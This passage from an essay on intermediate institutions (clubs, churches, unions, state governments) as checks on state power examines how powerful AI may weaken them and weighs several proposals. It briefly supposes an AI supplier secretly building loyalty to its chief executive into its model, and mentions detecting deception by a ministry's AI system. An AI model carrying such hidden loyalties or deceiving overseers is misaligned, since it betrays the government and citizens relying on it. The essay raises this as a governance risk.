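Germany had a dense network of clubs in the 1920s, and the Nazi Party made good use of it. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted clubs in 229 towns and cities and compared the counts with records of people joining the party. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 inhabitants joined in places with more clubs per person than the median, and about 28 in the rest. After accounting for religion, town size and the share of industrial workers, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in clubs was associated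 with at least 15% faster entry into the party.

Towns with many clubs in the 1920s had usually had many in the 1860s, and clubs had often taken part in the liberal revolution of 1848. To check whether the link between clubs and party membership arose because Nazi sympathisers founded clubs, Satyanath and colleagues used only the differences between towns that went back to the 1860s. The link remained strong, and it held for ordinary civic clubs as well as military associations. Party members apparently used choirs and sports clubs to meet people and win their trust.

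The clubs mattered most, relative to the Nazi Party's vote share, while the party was small. In 1928, when the party averaged 3.4% of the vote, one standard deviation more clubs was associated with a vote share 0.9 percentage points higher. In March 1933, when it averaged about 40%, the difference was 1.4 points. The early members then recruited others, so the clubs' indirect contribution was probably larger.

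The link also depended on politics. Outside Prussia, it was strong in states whose governments changed often and roughly zero in states with stable governments. Within Prussia, by far the largest state, it was small and could have been due to chance. The democratic coalition that governed Prussia from 1919 to 1932 cracked down on paramilitary groups, banned political uniforms and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking there. Satyanath and colleagues think that people in stable states had more reason to trust democracy. The bans may also have helped, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

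Most German clubs considered themselves apolitical. A choir gave its members friends and a place to meet, but it saw no reason to oppose a party that let it keep singing. Compared with the Norwegian teachers, it was hardly a check on power at all. The state of Prussia was a better check, because it had a large police force and a government that wanted to use it against the Nazis. In July 1932 the right-wing national government removed Prussia's ministers by decree. The ministers went to court instead of calling out their police or asking the unions to strike, and in October they won a partial ruling that did not give them back the police. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police. In May the new government seized the trade unions' offices, and it brought most other associations under Nazi control or closed them.

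German history therefore supports both sides. Independent clubs helped the Nazi Party grow, but once in power the Nazis clearly thought such associations worth destroying. A strong state government also slowed the party's growth until the central government removed that government from power.

### When the group is the oppressor

Even a group that restrains the state may treat its own members badly. Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. The tribe gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Martinez's children grew up in the pueblo but could not vote in tribal elections or inherit their mother's home. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear the family's claim of sex discrimination, largely to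 protect the tribe's self-government.

A rationalist liberal would say that the Court left the children without a remedy. A pluralist would reply that if the federal government could decide who belongs to one tribe, it could do so for every tribe, and that it had spent much of its history trying to break tribes up. A government that takes over a group's powers to stop it oppressing people can become a larger oppressor, and one that is much harder to leave.

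The reply is strongest when members can leave the group and the state's own record is poor, and weakest when members cannot leave. Black citizens of Mississippi in the 1950s needed protection from their own local officials, and only the federal government was strong enough to provide it. The usual solution is for the state to guarantee a few things, such as physical safety, a vote and the right to leave, without taking over the group's other affairs. These guarantees would not have satisfied Martinez, whose children wanted to stay.

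In *Reply 1.5*, Levy explains that he favours groups as counterweights because the modern state dominates everything else, and only as long as they remain intermediate. On this reasoning, AI that makes the central state more dominant strengthens the case for protecting groups from it. If AI instead made a few companies more powerful than the state, those companies would no longer be intermediaries, and the same reasoning would favour restraining them.

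### What a check depends on

An institution can resist more easily if it has its own income. English merchant towns lived on trade, whereas a county that gets most of its budget from a ministry can expect a smaller grant after it refuses an order. Legal standing also helps, but only as far as the courts are independent. Chile's Church had the right to file its petitions, and Prussia's ministers partly won their case, but the courts gave neither what it wanted.

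Members also need to be able to leave. Otherwise the leaders can make them comply with the government, as some lineage leaders in China have done, and still keep their following. But Levy's doubt matters here, because if leaving is too easy, nobody stays to fight. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyal members complain before they leave, which gives leaders time to change course. To check power well, an institution probably needs members who can leave but prefer to stay.

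Having several rival institutions protects people best when only one needs to be honest. If the government captures one church or newspaper, people can turn to another, and a single newspaper is enough to publish a secret. Rivals offer the least protection when the government needs only one willing supplier, because it can turn to another if one refuses. Qwest refused to hand over phone records, for example, but other phone companies complied.

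The last condition is that the institution performs a task the central government cannot do without. The king needed the English towns' tax collectors, and Quisling needed teachers. An institution can restrain a government that does not depend on it, as the Church's lawyers did under Chile's dictatorship. But the Church had money from abroad, a worldwide organisation and followers among the generals' supporters, and few tenants' associations have any of these.

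### Resistance without bargaining power

Powerful AI weakens that last condition first. It can do the work that made cities and unions necessary, even if cities keep their property and unions keep their right to sue. If Quisling had had AI tutors that could teach a class, he could have dismissed the teachers and kept the schools open. Parents might still have objected to what the tutors taught, but the teachers' refusal would have hindered him much less.

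Not all of the other ways to restrain a ruler depend on being needed. The ability to reveal facts will probably survive best. A union learns what happens at work because its members are there, and a government that has replaced the union's services cannot take that knowledge away. AI would also help people search records as large as the Chilean Church's. But credibility will be a problem, because AI can fabricate a document or video as easily as it can analyse one. An institution with a long record of accuracy should therefore become more valuable, and an unknown group with a true story may find it harder to persuade anyone.

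Organised opposition survives where leaders can lose elections, because a party or union can still persuade voters even if a strike by its members would no longer disrupt anything. Where elections do not matter, opposition relies on making the country hard to govern, and this leverage weakens as AI reduces the number of people the ruler needs. A large crowd might still frighten a ruler who depends on human soldiers.

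Shelter is more fragile because a church can hide people only if the police cannot find them or choose not to come in. Cameras and phone records make hiding harder, so shelter increasingly depends on laws that keep officials out, or on a government's fear of scandal.

Rights that a ruler granted for practical reasons can outlast those reasons. The 17 English towns that lost their trade still defended Parliament, in some cases centuries later. American churches kept their members and their ability to organise long after the New Deal took over much of their charity. But the English towns still governed themselves after their harbours silted up, so they are better evidence about institutions that become poor than about institutions that lose their function.

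So intermediate institutions would still restrain a democratic government with powerful AI, mostly through elections, courts and publicity, but they would restrain a dictator much less. The danger is a democratic government moving towards dictatorship, because it would meet less obstruction along the way than Quisling did.

### Equipping the other branches of government

One proposal is to give legislatures, courts and state governments their own access to the most capable AI. Legislatures and courts are part of the central state rather than intermediaries, but a union's right to sue is of little use if judges cannot keep up with an automated ministry.

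Congress has built its own sources of expertise before. In 1974, after a long dispute with President Richard Nixon over spending, it created the Congressional Budget Office so that it would no longer have to rely on the president's figures. The office has often embarrassed presidents of both parties. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on scientific questions, but stopped funding that office in 1995.

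An AI system working for a legislature could examine every decision an agency makes instead of a small sample. It could find, for example, that a benefits system rejects more claims from cities that voted for the opposition. It would need the agency's records to do this, so a right to the data matters as much as the model. Courts would need AI to keep up with a ministry that can prepare a million cases. Without it, judges could not read every case themselves and may approve whatever the ministry's software recommends. The judges' software will not help much if it comes from the ministry's supplier and has the same faults.

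State governments are the most promising recipients of AI under this proposal, because they already collect taxes and have lawyers and elected leaders. AI would help them reveal facts and go to court, which are checks that survive automation. It would not restore the leverage they lose when automation ends Washington's need for their police.

### Several suppliers

A government that buys from several AI companies is harder for any one of them to control. If one supplier secretly builds loyalty to its chief executive into its model, another company's model might detect the first model's odd decisions. Buying from several companies also helps a city or a union, which can switch if one supplier raises prices or gives in to political pressure.

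A government that wants to do something wrong benefits from having several suppliers, because if one refuses, it can turn to another, as the US defence department found when Anthropic refused its terms. Buying from several companies therefore protects the state from its suppliers better than it protects citizens from the state, unless the law sets the same limits for every supplier and someone outside the department checks that officials obey them.

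### Systems that local bodies govern together

Local bodies can sometimes get the benefits of scale without giving their records to the central government. For example, some American states run and fund a non-profit, the Electronic Registration Information Center, which compares their records to find voters who have moved, died or registered twice. Each state decides what to do with the results. The organisation does some of the same work as the federal SAVE system, but the federal government does not control it.

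The arrangement meets most of the conditions. Its members fund it, can leave it, and keep their own voter rolls. Their freedom to leave is also a weakness. Nine states withdrew in 2022 and 2023 after critics accused the arrangement of helping Democrats, which made the data less complete for the remaining members. A national system avoids this problem because no state can leave it.

Cities or unions could share an AI model, jointly paying for the computers and voting on changes to the software. This would suit work such as checking housing claims, where small bodies face the same rules and none can afford its own engineers. But whoever administers the shared system would gain power over its members, so members would need to be able to take their records elsewhere. The principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions should be made at the most local level able to handle them, favours this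 arrangement.

### Buterin's case for deliberate diffusion

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wants to spread technology itself. His December 2025 essay *Balance of Power* argues that large organisations used to have two natural limits. They were hard to coordinate, and their knowledge leaked out as employees left and competitors copied them. Automation weakens the first limit because a company or state can now do more with fewer people. Proprietary software weakens the second because millions of people can use a product without being able to study or change it.

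Buterin concludes that governments should deliberately make technology spread. For example, they could ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, or tax products more heavily if their makers keep the technology secret. He also favours tools that work with a large company's product without the company's permission, so people can keep using a platform but view it through software they choose.

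The diffusion of AI models would help most with the condition that there be several rivals. More companies could build good models, and more associations could run one without permission. But diffusion does not give a church an income or a union the right to sue, and the police can download the same model as the protesters. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that diffusion would help most where society is already nearly a match for the state. Where the state is far ahead, it also has the cameras, databases and prisons, so equal access to software would leave most of its advantage in place.

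### Spreading the means of harm

The main objection is that powerful AI can help people kill as well as organise. Aum Shinrikyo was a registered religious organisation in Japan with thousands of members, a large income and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. Police had been reluctant to investigate Aum because it was a religious body. Aum had several features that help an intermediary resist the state, and better technical advice might have made its attacks far worse.

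In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a new technology let small groups cause mass destruction. Preventing that destruction might require extremely effective policing and surveillance of almost everyone. Spreading dangerous AI too freely could therefore lead frightened citizens to demand the concentrated power that spreading it was supposed to prevent.

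Buterin accepts that wider diffusion makes harm easier and answers that societies should build defences faster, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to break into. These defences protect people without watching them. But an attacker needs only one weakness, and refitting a country's buildings takes much longer than copying a file.

The proposals carry different risks. If a court or a state government uses a model on a supplier's computers, the supplier can refuse dangerous requests and close the account. A downloaded model gives its user more independence, but nobody can take it back. The choice is easier when a model with modest abilities is enough, as it is for much of the work associations do. A tenants' union, for example, can read a housing law without a model capable of designing a virus. But a legislature trying to detect deception by a ministry's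 most capable system may need a model almost as capable, and for now that probably means renting one from a company the government can pressure.
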